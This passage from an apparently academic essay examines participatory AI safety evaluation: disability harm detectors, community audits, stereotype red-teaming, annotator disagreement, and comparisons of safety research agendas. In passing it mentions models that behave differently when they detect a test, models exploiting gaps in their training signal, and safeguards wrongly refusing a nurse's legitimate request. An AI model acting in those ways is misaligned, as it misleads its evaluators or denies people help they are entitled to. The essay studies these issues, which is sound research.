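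The researchers also dropped criteria on which participants disagreed, such as whether a guide cane may have red tape on it. In the United Kingdom, red bands on a white cane mean that the user is deaf as well as blind, so dropping this criterion could exclude deafblind people. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge the general risk of reproducing dominant views within the community by keeping only what everyone accepts.

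### Detectors that miss a community's harms

*Harm is not Universal* (Xu, Thieme and colleagues, 2026) examined general-purpose detectors of harmful images. Blind people and people with dwarfism wrote 800 prompts describing how they wanted to appear in everyday scenes. Three image generators produced 2,400 pictures from these prompts, and the detectors classified all of them as safe. But annotators using guidelines specific to each community judged 32.2% of the pictures for blind people and 37.5% of those for people with dwarfism to be harmful. Some of the harmful pictures showed blind people wearing blindfolds or women with dwarfism wearing beards.

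The definition accounts for part of this gap. Two of the six harms in the guidelines on dwarfism are leaving people out of the picture and leaving out people with dwarfism. A detector designed to flag violence or hate can't detect that somebody is missing, and a user might call such a picture a failure to follow instructions rather than a harmful image. Xu and colleagues have a reason to count these omissions as harms, because a generator that keeps leaving out the same people makes them invisible. But the headline figures combine omissions with insulting pictures, and a developer would fix the two problems differently.

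Giving the detectors the community's guidelines did not help much. Xu and colleagues scored them with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high only if a detector finds most of the harmful images and raises few false alarms. Random guessing scored 0.32 for blindness and 0.37 for dwarfism, and most models scored close to 0. Giving models labeled examples or breaking the guidelines into specific yes-or-no questions raised the best scores to 0.50 and 0.78, compared with about 0.9 for detectors of more familiar harms.

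A community that changes its mind can also replace one of the specific questions much more easily than it can retrain a model. When Xu and colleagues trained a small model on the guidelines and then added or removed a harm, the model adapted only partly.

Five disability experts, rather than blind people or people with dwarfism as a group, drafted the guidelines and labeled the images. The experts were researchers with long-standing ties to the communities, and two advocacy organizations checked and refined their guidelines. Xu and colleagues chose this arrangement to spare community members from looking at hundreds of offensive pictures. In a check on 100 images, the experts agreed well with one another, especially about dwarfism, which shows that they applied the guidelines consistently. Members of the communities might still have labeled the pictures differently.

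### An audit that begins before the test

An evaluation of outputs may come too late if the fault lies in what a company set out to build. In *Queering the Audits*, Pranav, Valentine and colleagues (2026) report on a 90-minute workshop at which 16 queer people, most with a technical background in AI, examined mental health chatbots for queer youth, free chatbots funded by advertising, filters for sexually explicit images, and the labeling of hateful content. In each case, participants traced harms back to how someone had defined the problem and collected the data. For image filters, they asked who had decided what "sexually explicit" means.

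This agrees with Harding's claim that shared assumptions do the most damage in the context of discovery, but only weakly supports it. The worksheet asked participants to say who had decided that the problem needed solving, so it directed their attention to that stage. Pranav and colleagues acknowledge this influence. They also say that they did not compare their audit with one done without the community, so they can't show that it found anything a technical audit would miss.

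The participants worried that the chatbot for queer youth would replace professional help, but added that some young people can't safely see a therapist, and for them access to the chatbot may outweigh its harms. Comparing the chatbot only with a good therapist would therefore give the wrong result for these users, so an evaluation should also compare it with having nobody to talk to.

### Testing a model for stereotypes about oneself

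People who red-team a model for stereotypes about their own group have to look for outputs that insult them. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, studied how this affected 20 people who had attended universities outside Seoul, which many South Koreans take as a sign of low ability. Each participant completed psychological questionnaires before and after spending up to 45 minutes testing a model for this stereotype.

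| Measure | Change after the session |
|---|---|
| Distress | Large increase |
| Negative feelings | Large increase |
| Awareness of stigma | Medium to large increase |
| Regard for one's own group | Small to medium decrease |
| Individual self-esteem | No significant change |
| Positive feelings | No significant change |

Five of the 20 participants reacted strongly enough that the researchers recommended follow-up support. Some believed the model's statements showed what society secretly thinks of them. One person whose attempts all failed felt ashamed of having tried to make a model call them inferior.

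Yet most participants were willing to do it again, and 14 said the session was too short. They said they had gone from passively using AI to being able to protect others, and several felt that their experience of discrimination had become a kind of expertise. They also became slower to trust AI models, which may be useful in itself.

The study had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of testing a model from that of spending 45 minutes thinking about a painful stereotype. The fall in regard for the group only just reached statistical significance, and with this many measures one such result could be chance. The researchers took their second set of measurements immediately after the testing, so the study doesn't show how long the distress lasts or what happens to someone who does the work every day.

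Kim, Lim and colleagues took precautions that other teams could copy. They excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, watched for distress during the session, offered a guided breathing exercise and a debriefing, and gave participants contacts for free counseling. Anyone could stop at any time and still receive full pay. Because they screened applicants, the results may understate the effect on an unscreened group.

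Leaving the work to a company's regular testers also has drawbacks. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who do red teaming or work closely with red teamers. They found that organizations marginalized their more vulnerable red teamers, and that subtle risks to vulnerable users often went unnoticed until after a product's release.

A team can reduce the burden on affected people by asking them only for what no one else can supply. Survivors of partner abuse could help define the harm and describe realistic situations without reading any transcripts. Those who want to judge outputs could do so in short sessions, with the choice to skip a topic. DisaBench's annotators worked for no more than 60 to 90 minutes at a time and could hand over categories that upset them. This division of work is a proposal, and it would fail if the important harms showed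 up only in outputs that nobody had thought to describe beforehand.

### When annotators disagree

DisaBench shows how much a measured harm rate can depend on the rule for handling disagreement between annotators. The rate is 12.8% if a response counts as harmful only when both annotators say so, and 40% if one annotator is enough. The published rate of 23.6% lies between these because an outsider settled the disputes.

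The usual solutions are to average the labels or go with the majority. Both work well when there is one right answer and annotators make independent mistakes, as with the teams' own errors in the phone app example, but they work badly when only a few people can see the harm. About 16% of the world's population has a significant disability, according to a World Health Organization estimate that Kim, Tanase and Mallon cite. Suppose a team picks five annotators at random from this population, and the disabled annotators would recognize a certain harm and the others would not. The chance that at least one of the five will notice it is 58%, but the chance that a majority will is only 3%.

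Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, argue that discarding minority judgments in this way loses knowledge as well as being unfair. It also hides how uncertain the labels are. Someone who learns that annotators were split on a quarter of a dataset should have less confidence in a model trained on it. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studied disagreement over what is hateful or merely offensive in one dataset, and its results suggest that majority labels make models overconfident on the cases where confidence is least justified. It hypothesizes that the same happens with safety benchmarks. The dataset had only three annotators per post, so a two-to-one split might also mean that one of them misread the post.

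A team could instead report results separately for each group of annotators. This would show, for instance, if blind people object to an answer that others accept. But it works only if the team has chosen the right groups and has enough people in each. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) found that demographic traits such as age predicted ratings of toxic comments fairly well but did little to predict ratings in DICES, a large dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) cites DICES as evidence that demographic factors systematically predict disagreement. Both can be right, because a real difference between groups can account for little of the variation between people.

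The same mental health study found that board-certified psychiatrists did not reliably agree on whether an AI model's responses were therapeutically appropriate. Their disagreement came from different clinical frameworks rather than demographics. A team that had sorted the psychiatrists by age and gender would have found no pattern and might have concluded that the disagreement was noise.

Fazelpour and Fleisher argue that belonging to a demographic group is not the same as having a standpoint, so adding two disabled annotators to a panel doesn't guarantee the insight a team hopes for and may give the team false confidence. They suggest working with community leaders and advocacy organizations, whose members are more likely to have developed a standpoint.

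The remaining option is to treat the disagreement as a finding and look for its cause. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes three causes and a response to each. The team should improve the instructions if annotators misunderstood the task, rewrite the policy if it is unclear, and design for more than one set of values if groups have different priorities.

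To find out which cause is at work, a team needs annotators' reasons as well as their labels. *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of how diverse annotators judge AI-generated images, found that their judgments reflect social context for which existing annotation frameworks leave no room. For the disputed answers about pity, a team could take the following steps, which combine these suggestions with Longino's conditions for fair criticism:

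1. Ask both annotators to write a sentence explaining their label before they see each other's.
2. Correct any misreading and let them label the response again.
3. If they still disagree, let them discuss the wording of the guideline, and rewrite it if they were reading it differently.
4. If they agree on the wording but not on the label, keep both labels and publish the reasons.
5. Report the harm rate as a range, with disputed responses counted first as safe and then as harmful.

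Suppose a model praises a wheelchair user for going shopping alone. One annotator finds this kind, while another hears surprise that a disabled person can shop. Giving the annotators more instructions will not make either of them wrong. The developer could still learn that the praise offends some of the people it is meant for and can be left out without making the answer worse.

During discussion, a confident expert may talk a hesitant annotator out of a correct judgment, especially if the expert decides who gets more work. The annotators should therefore write down their reasons before they discuss them.

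### Tests of catastrophic capability

Fazelpour and Fleisher think some of this applies even to tests of dangerous capabilities, although whether a model can help someone attack a power grid is a question of fact. They mention red teaming for biological threats, which people describe as objective but which draws on many kinds of expertise, including knowledge of who might misuse a system and how. They also imagine an evaluator who knows of other datasets that someone could combine with a model's output. She alone spots the resulting privacy risk, so a majority vote would treat her as an outlier.

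The studies of disability, culture and stereotypes don't cover such capabilities, and Fazelpour and Fleisher don't work out how the tests should change, so the changes below are proposals. They mostly concern the people who would have to defend themselves or live with the damage.

OpenAI's threshold for "High" cyber capability refers to attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. A rural clinic with one part-time technician is not such a target. In an invented example, a model succeeds in 5% of its attacks on well-protected networks and in 60% of its attacks on clinics like this one. The result of the evaluation then depends on the mix of targets:

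| Mix of targets | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| 90% well protected, 10% like the clinic | 10.5% |
| 20% well protected, 80% like the clinic | 49% |

With a pass mark of 15%, the model passes on the first mix and fails badly on the second. A team should report the two success rates separately and ask people who run small clinics, schools and water systems what protection they have. This matters most for cheaper and less capable models. OpenAI's Astra already met the company's Critical threshold, so its developers would learn little more about its abilities by testing it on weaker targets.

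For the most capable models, it would be more useful to test the defense. Evaluators could ask how long the clinic would take to notice an attack, whom the technician could call at night, and whether the staff could treat patients on paper in the meantime. Some developers argue that AI will help defenders as much as attackers. An evaluation could check this by giving the same model to a clinic's technician instead of a professional security team, and limiting the technician to their usual time and budget.

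Languages raise a similar problem. DisaBench's prompts are all in English, and Kim, Tanase and Mallon warn that translating them would not be enough, because the same word can be official in one language and insulting in another. A developer that tests its safeguards against dangerous requests only in English doesn't know whether they work in Swahili, or whether anyone who monitors for misuse could read a conversation in Sheng. Safeguards can also block legitimate requests. If a nurse in Nairobi describes the symptoms of an outbreak and the model refuses to answer because it mistakes her for an attacker, the safeguard has weakened the defense against disease. An evaluation should count missed dangerous requests and mistaken refusals separately for each language, because an average across languages could hide bad results behind good ones in English.

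The team should treat disagreement among experts differently here than in the case of pity. If four biologists think a model's answer gives an attacker no real help and a fifth thinks it does, they can't all be right. The team should record the fifth biologist's reasons and look for a safe way to check them before accepting the majority's label. Until then, it can report how the overall result would change if the fifth were right. The experts may also all assume, for example, that hospitals would quickly detect an outbreak. The hospital cleaner without sick pay could give them a reason to doubt that.

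Secrecy limits how far outsiders can take part. A developer can't show dangerous answers about biology to a public workshop, and it may have to keep test items private so that nobody trains a model on them. But the people at risk can still help choose the targets, describe the defenses and decide which consequences count, because none of this requires seeing the answers.

Other parts of these evaluations would stay the same, such as tests of whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test. Changing the labels or inviting more people would not make up for a badly designed experiment.

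## Whether the method produces a different agenda

Rewriting one threat model or one evaluation does not show that a whole field would choose different problems if it started from marginalized lives. Comparing research agendas comes closer. Two agendas can differ in the questions they list, the priority they give each question and, at least implicitly, their view of what evidence would answer it.

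A question is new if it appears in one agenda and nothing in the other covers it. For instance, a question about how much a model helps strangers break into networks doesn't cover whether a household agent will help one member of the household watch another. Two agendas can also contain the same questions but rank them differently, so that tests in African languages are urgent in one and a detail in the other. Or they can contain the same question but call for different evidence. To find out whether safety labels are reliable, researchers following one agenda might measure how often labelers agree, while those following the other might also ask a labeler why she marked a harmful answer safe.

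Such a comparison is easy to bias. "Misuse of AI" already covers what Mark does, so Anna's case adds nothing new to an agenda with such a broad item. Priority is hard to compare because few agendas rank their questions. The best substitute is prominence, meaning whether a topic has its own heading or only a line in a longer list.

### The existing agendas

Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025) is about preventing future AI systems from causing catastrophes, such as mass loss of life or permanent loss of human control. Anthropic asked members of its Alignment Science team to describe open problems they considered important, then sorted the answers into categories. Some problems concern measurement, such as whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached an answer. Others concern AI control (safeguards that would stop a model from causing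 a catastrophe even if it tried). The list also covers scalable oversight (supervising systems on tasks that their human supervisors can't judge well), jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what it would normally refuse), and ways to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Anthropic calls the list a "tasting menu", so a missing topic is only weak evidence that its researchers consider it unimportant.

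*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Maharaj and colleagues, 2025) came out of an April 2025 conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. A committee drafted it from the *International AI Safety Report* and earlier agendas, including ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Participants commented in several rounds. It covers assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release, but leaves out research on policy.

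This process is good at finding what experts agree on but poor at finding what they all overlook. The draft came from existing agendas, and a problem that only two participants recognized would hardly count as a consensus.

A second meeting in May 2026 led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It adds a fourth area, societal resilience, which means preparing society for misuse and failures that nobody prevented. It also pays more attention to psychological harm and to "nudification", the use of AI to make fake nude images of real people. In a passage on AI's effects on society, it calls for considering under-represented people, including an estimated 6.8 billion who don't use generative AI.

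Both editions complement the *International AI Safety Report*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs and 29 governments back. The 2026 report groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, as Silva and Oduro note. It reviews evidence and leaves the list of priorities to the Singapore meetings. It also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which early precautions may turn out to be unnecessary, but waiting for clear evidence may leave some risks neglected. Clear evidence could take a long time to emerge for a harm that victims don't report, like Mark's surveillance of Anna.

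### Agendas from affected people and regions

In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025), 25 researchers and practitioners describe the risks of AI in Africa and propose a response. They define AI safety to include socioeconomic and environmental harms as well as risks to humanity's existence. Their cases include criminals in Ghana who use deepfakes to impersonate relatives and steal mobile money, diagnostic tools that stop working in power cuts, and a telecom company whose chatbot has reduced the need for call-center staff.

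Segun and colleagues reviewed national strategies, the African Union's AI strategy and an international index. Only 11 of the 41 African countries in the index showed any activity on AI safety and reliability. They propose a policy approach based on human rights, an African AI Safety Institute, public education, an early warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages, and a yearly forum.

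They share Harding's aim of bringing in neglected perspectives but did not use her method. They don't cite her or describe any interviews or workshops, and they took their three categories of risk from the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*. Some of their material fits those categories badly. For example, they list dependence on foreign cloud providers under malicious use, although selling cloud services isn't a misuse of AI. Dorothy Smith's worry about starting research with a ready-made concept applies here. A team following Harding might have begun with the people who sort discarded computers at the Agbogbloshie dump in Accra and chosen its categories afterwards.

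People within a region also have very different amounts of power. The African agenda discusses call-center and gig workers but doesn't mention data labeling, so Ruth's problem is missing from it too. Governments would give another account. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) examined African leaders' speeches and national strategies and found that governments pay close attention to AI's opportunities and comparatively little to its safety.

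DAIR, the Distributed AI Research Institute that Timnit Gebru founded, comes closer to Harding's method. DAIR's account of its second anniversary lists seven principles: community, trust and time, knowledge production, redistribution, accountability, interrogating power, and imagination. DAIR encourages its researchers, who are spread over 14 countries, to stay in the communities they know instead of flying in to collect data. DAIR's *Research philosophy* adds that the institute wants to study the "decision makers and tech elites" whom AI researchers have rarely questioned.

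These principles resemble both of Harding's demands, although strong reflexivity would also require DAIR to study its own researchers and funders. The principles are mainly about how to do research, and they don't include a ranked list of problems to compare with the Singapore Consensus.

In *Rethinking AI Safety* (2025), Becerra Sandoval and Jing start from the history of community practices of road and driver safety. Silva and Oduro describe the paper as an argument, from outside the field, for community-based safety, and note that it names Black communities. The paper therefore draws on history, whereas Harding's method also looks at what people do and what happens to them today.

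*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) also draws on road safety, through Ralph Nader's criticism of the car industry. It argues that a model's safety depends on the larger system people use it in, and that the controls against failure may lie outside the model. Parents who get a crossing built outside a school make the road safer without changing any car. Similarly, a direct line from a women's shelter to an AI company could protect Anna without changing the model.

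### The agendas item by item

The table compares the three existing agendas with those of DAIR and of Segun and colleagues. The last column is a judgment, and someone who worded the items more broadly would find fewer differences.

| Item | Existing agendas | Agendas from affected people or regions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | A main topic for Anthropic and the Singapore Consensus | Accountability for armed drones, and a say for affected communities | Coincides |
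| Cyberattacks and fraud | Attacks on software and infrastructure | Mobile-money scams and weakly protected government websites | Coincides |
| Sexual deepfakes | Part of a policy area in the 2026 Singapore Consensus | Abuse of women and girls | Coincides |
| Preparing for failures | The fourth area of the 2026 Singapore Consensus | Early warnings for journalists and peacebuilders | Coincides |
| Tests in many languages | One of several challenges for benchmarks | Part of one of five recommendations | New order |
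| Jobs and inequality | Two of many topics for field tests | A main risk | New order |
| False information | One of many topics for field tests | A threat to elections, ethnic peace and the control of epidemics | New order |
| Conduct of AI companies | Study of the internal processes that let safeguards fail | Outsiders' study of decision makers | Different evidence |
| Dependence on foreign cloud providers | Not a policy area in the 2026 Singapore Consensus | A main risk | New question |
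| Electronic waste | Not a policy area in the 2026 Singapore Consensus | A danger to informal recyclers | New question |
| Biological weapons | A policy area in the 2026 Singapore Consensus | Not among the African agenda's risks | Only in existing agendas |
| Models that deceive their testers | A topic for Anthropic and the Singapore Consensus | Not among the African agenda's risks | Only in existing agendas |

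Most of the items also appear in the Singapore Consensus, though some are more or less prominent there. Only two are new, and the Consensus might have left them out even if everyone at the meeting had thought them important, because it is limited to technical research. That limit also explains why it doesn't propose an African AI Safety Institute.

Segun and colleagues report that Meta's automated moderation in the Middle East and North Africa wrongly flagged posts 77% of the time in 2020, while its moderation failed to catch some violent content during the war in Tigray. Someone who has seen software fail in both ways has reason to rank tests in local languages above other technical challenges, as the new order does.

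An item that appears on both agendas can also mean different things in each. Anthropic's work on oversight is about how people can supervise a model, whereas Segun and colleagues want affected communities to help decide how AI is designed, used and governed. They also use "loss of control" in a heading about military AI, where they discuss armed groups that might hijack it. The Singapore Consensus uses the phrase for AI systems that escape human control.

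The last two rows matter as much as the new questions. If researchers took their whole agenda from the African paper, they would stop studying whether models behave differently when they detect a test, a danger that people are unlikely to notice in their daily lives.

A difference in evidence may be the easiest kind for a laboratory to use, since it can keep all its questions. Anthropic asks what to do when a model's training signal contains systematic errors. It calls the signal R, which might be what annotators judge to be correct, and calls what is actually correct R*. A capable model may learn to predict and exploit the gap between R and R*, as a clever student learns which wrong answers a less intelligent teacher will accept.

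The gap between R and R* in Ruth's labels has a different cause, the platform's rejection rule. An AI assistant that explained the right answer to her wouldn't close the gap, but changing the rule might. A laboratory could therefore include labels produced under rejection rules when it tests oversight methods. This would apply Harding's approach to a question that Anthropic already asks.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus describes a study of posts on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Discussion of attachment and emotional dependence there rose sharply nearly six months before major outlets reported the problem. The posts came from people who use ChatGPT, so this kind of evidence would probably miss Anna.

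### Whether this is AI ethics under another name

A skeptic could accept the whole table and say that its new items are simply AI ethics. Silva and Oduro's categories for ethics research already include labor and data work, environmental impact, surveillance and perspectives from the Global South. *Unsafe at any AUC* argues that AI safety is, and ought to be, about present harms that fall disproportionately on marginalized communities. If Harding's method leads only to topics that another field already studies, it has produced nothing new, and calling those topics "safety" may be a way to claim the safety field's funding and influence.

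The charge is largely right about the African agenda. Segun and colleagues chose a definition of safety that includes discrimination in lending and the water that data centers use, so naturally both appear on their list. Using a broad definition isn't dishonest, but topics that are on an agenda because the definition includes them don't count as discoveries.

This argument is less convincing for questions that arise from particular lives. One such question is whether rejection rules lead labelers to approve dangerous answers, which concerns safeguards against misuse. Another is whether training an agent to follow instructions makes it more useful to a controlling partner, which concerns a standard alignment technique. Both belong to AI safety even on the narrow definition, and someone who studies labelers' wages or algorithmic discrimination would not necessarily ask either. Silva and Oduro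 found that few ethics papers draw on data from participants, so most do not use Harding's method.

Topics also move between the fields without Harding's method. The 2026 Singapore Consensus now includes nudification and users' mental health among its priorities, and attributes the new emphasis to the growth in incidents. A topic's label is therefore weak evidence about how researchers found it. A better check is to remove the labels and ask whether the question would change an experiment, a safeguard or a funding decision. The worked ranking of problems had no column for the field's name, so Anna's problem would have scored the same under either name.

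In practice, the name can still matter. Silva and Oduro warn that people might read their findings as a case for absorbing research on race into AI safety on that field's existing terms. This could happen to Anna's problem if a safety team accepted it only as a jailbreak to fix.

A broad definition can also make a government's record look better than it is. Segun and colleagues count 36 African countries with data protection laws and 39 with laws on cybersecurity or cybercrime, which they regard as foundations for AI safety. A minister could cite such a law as safety work, although nobody could learn from it whether a new model can help an attacker.

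### Evidence from medicine and patents

Medical researchers have compared what affected people want to know with what researchers study. The James Lind Alliance, a British initiative, brings patients, carers and health professionals together to agree on questions about treatments. Between 2007 and 2014, its partnerships did this for conditions such as type 1 diabetes. In *Patients’, clinicians’ and the research communities’ priorities for treatment research*, Crowe, Fenton and colleagues (2015) compared the kinds of treatment in these questions with those in registered trials from 2003 to 2012, and found what they call an important mismatch. Their corrected table covers 126 treatments from the partnerships' priorities and 1,069 from non-commercial trials, with commercial trials counted separately.

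The pattern also appears in kidney disease research. *Assessing the extent to which current clinical research is consistent with patient priorities* measured how much of the research in leading journals, trial registries and projects backed by major national funders addressed the top ten research priorities of patients on or near dialysis. In each source, only about 20% addressed any of them. Four of the ten received almost no attention, though patients in earlier studies had consistently named most of those four as important.

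The figure was similar for funders and for journals, so editors rejecting work on patients' priorities can't be the whole explanation. But both studies compare what people wanted with what researchers carried out, and researchers might also want work that nobody will pay for. A better comparison would ask researchers and patients the same questions before either group had to find the money.

This is evidence that affected people choose different questions, but it doesn't show that the partnerships used Harding's method, which starts from people's daily lives. The partnerships asked people for their priorities instead. A dialysis patient might rank fatigue first without knowing that the clinic's timetable makes it worse.

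Agendas on the same subject can differ a good deal. *A primary care research agenda for multiple long-term conditions* compared its ten priority questions with earlier lists, one of which reflected the views of older patients. Five had no clear overlap with any earlier list. A comparison between safety agendas therefore needs a baseline for how much such agendas usually differ. If two groups of safety researchers working separately would agree on only half their questions, an agenda from domestic workers that shares half its questions with the researchers' agendas differs no more than usual.

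Koning and colleagues (2021) studied inventors' gender and the subjects of their patents. In the introduction to *Roadmap on biomaterials for women's health*, Fogg and Oyen summarize this kind of research as finding that inventions for women's health come disproportionately from women. This is a reason to expect that the subjects of AI safety research also depend partly on who does it.

Comparing male and female inventors doesn't test Harding's method, because it doesn't compare ways of choosing a problem. A woman may invent a device for women because of her own experience, because a company hired her for that work, or because investors turned down her other ideas. A man may invent the same device because he started from what his patients go through. To test the method, someone would have to compare inventors of the same gender who chose their problems in different ways.

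*Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety*, from Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, describes related work in AI that Deep Ganguli of Anthropic presented at the 2023 workshop. A model trained on a crowdsourced "constitution", or set of principles, did modestly better on tests of bias than one trained on a constitution written by researchers. This comparison is closer to an experiment than the medical studies are, but the crowd was not a marginalized group, and it helped decide how a model should behave rather than what researchers should study.

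### Commitments that came before the method

Even a large difference between agendas might have nothing to do with where the researchers started, because many of them already held strong political views that could have led to the same questions. Gebru joined Google in 2018 intending to change it from within, and Communications of the ACM reports that she was already warning about harm to underprivileged communities. After Google dismissed her, she founded DAIR, which the MacArthur Foundation, one of its funders, describes as "designed to counter Big Tech’s pervasive influence". Someone with that goal would probably study powerful companies whether or not she first spent months with data workers.

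Segun and colleagues write that Africa has every historical reason to focus on sovereignty. That may well be true, but then a concern with foreign cloud providers could have come from their reading of colonial history, without any new inquiry into people's lives.

The existing agendas have the same problem. Anthropic's team set out to prevent catastrophes, so it found questions about catastrophes. The comparison is therefore between two groups that differ in starting points, values, training and funders all at once.

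An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that teams search for useful questions missing from the existing agendas, and that the average team finds the following number:

| | Starts from a standard briefing | Starts from accounts of ordinary days |
|---|---|---|
| No prior commitment to the people concerned | 1 | 3 |
| Strong prior commitment to them | 5 | 6 |

From published agendas, we can mostly compare the top left cell with the bottom right one, which differ by five questions. The starting point adds only two questions for uncommitted teams and one for committed teams, and commitment accounts for the rest of the difference. The method would still be worth using, especially for uncommitted teams, for which it triples the number of questions.

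Individual careers don't settle the question either. In *Marie-Therese Png*, a Future of Life Institute interview, the Oxford researcher describes entering the field through effective altruism and a student group on existential risk. Png still asks how the risks of AI fall on different parts of the world, and criticizes the discussion of existential risk for overlooking disasters and genocides in the Global South. So someone can enter the field in the usual way and ask unusual questions. But Png already cared about reducing poverty, which may explain those questions as well as any method could.

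The 2026 edition from the second Singapore meeting came closer than the first edition to the African agenda on deepfakes and on preparing society for failures. Stephanie Kasaon, who co-wrote the African agenda, contributed to the 2026 edition, and she and other new participants may have helped bring about this change. But incidents of misuse also rose sharply between the meetings, and the 2026 edition cites them as the reason for adding societal resilience.

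An experiment could separate these causes better. Eighty safety researchers would each write down ten research questions, along with their political views and past activism. A random half would then spend two weeks with data workers or domestic workers and follow the steps for turning a day's events into a research question. The other half would spend the same time with outsiders who aren't marginalized, such as insurers who pay for software failures. Everyone would then revise their list. Judges who didn't know whom each researcher had spent time with would decide which questions were new, and other teams would run small studies on a sample of the questions to see which produced useful results.

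If both halves improved equally, contact with outsiders would explain the benefit, as Longino's account suggests, and the insurers might be easier to recruit. If only the half that worked with data workers or domestic workers improved, that would support Harding's claim much better than any comparison of published agendas can.

Harding could object that two weeks is too short to achieve a standpoint, since she expected researchers to take up the causes of the people they learn from. Commitment to those causes would then be part of how the method works, so adjusting for it would remove some of the effect the analysis is meant to measure.

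The objection is fair only for commitment that develops during the research. Asking about people's views before and after the two weeks would help to distinguish this from commitment they already had, and a second trial could last a year. If the benefit appeared only in people who had been activists for a decade, a safety team could not get it by following six steps. The team would have to share control of its agenda with such activists.
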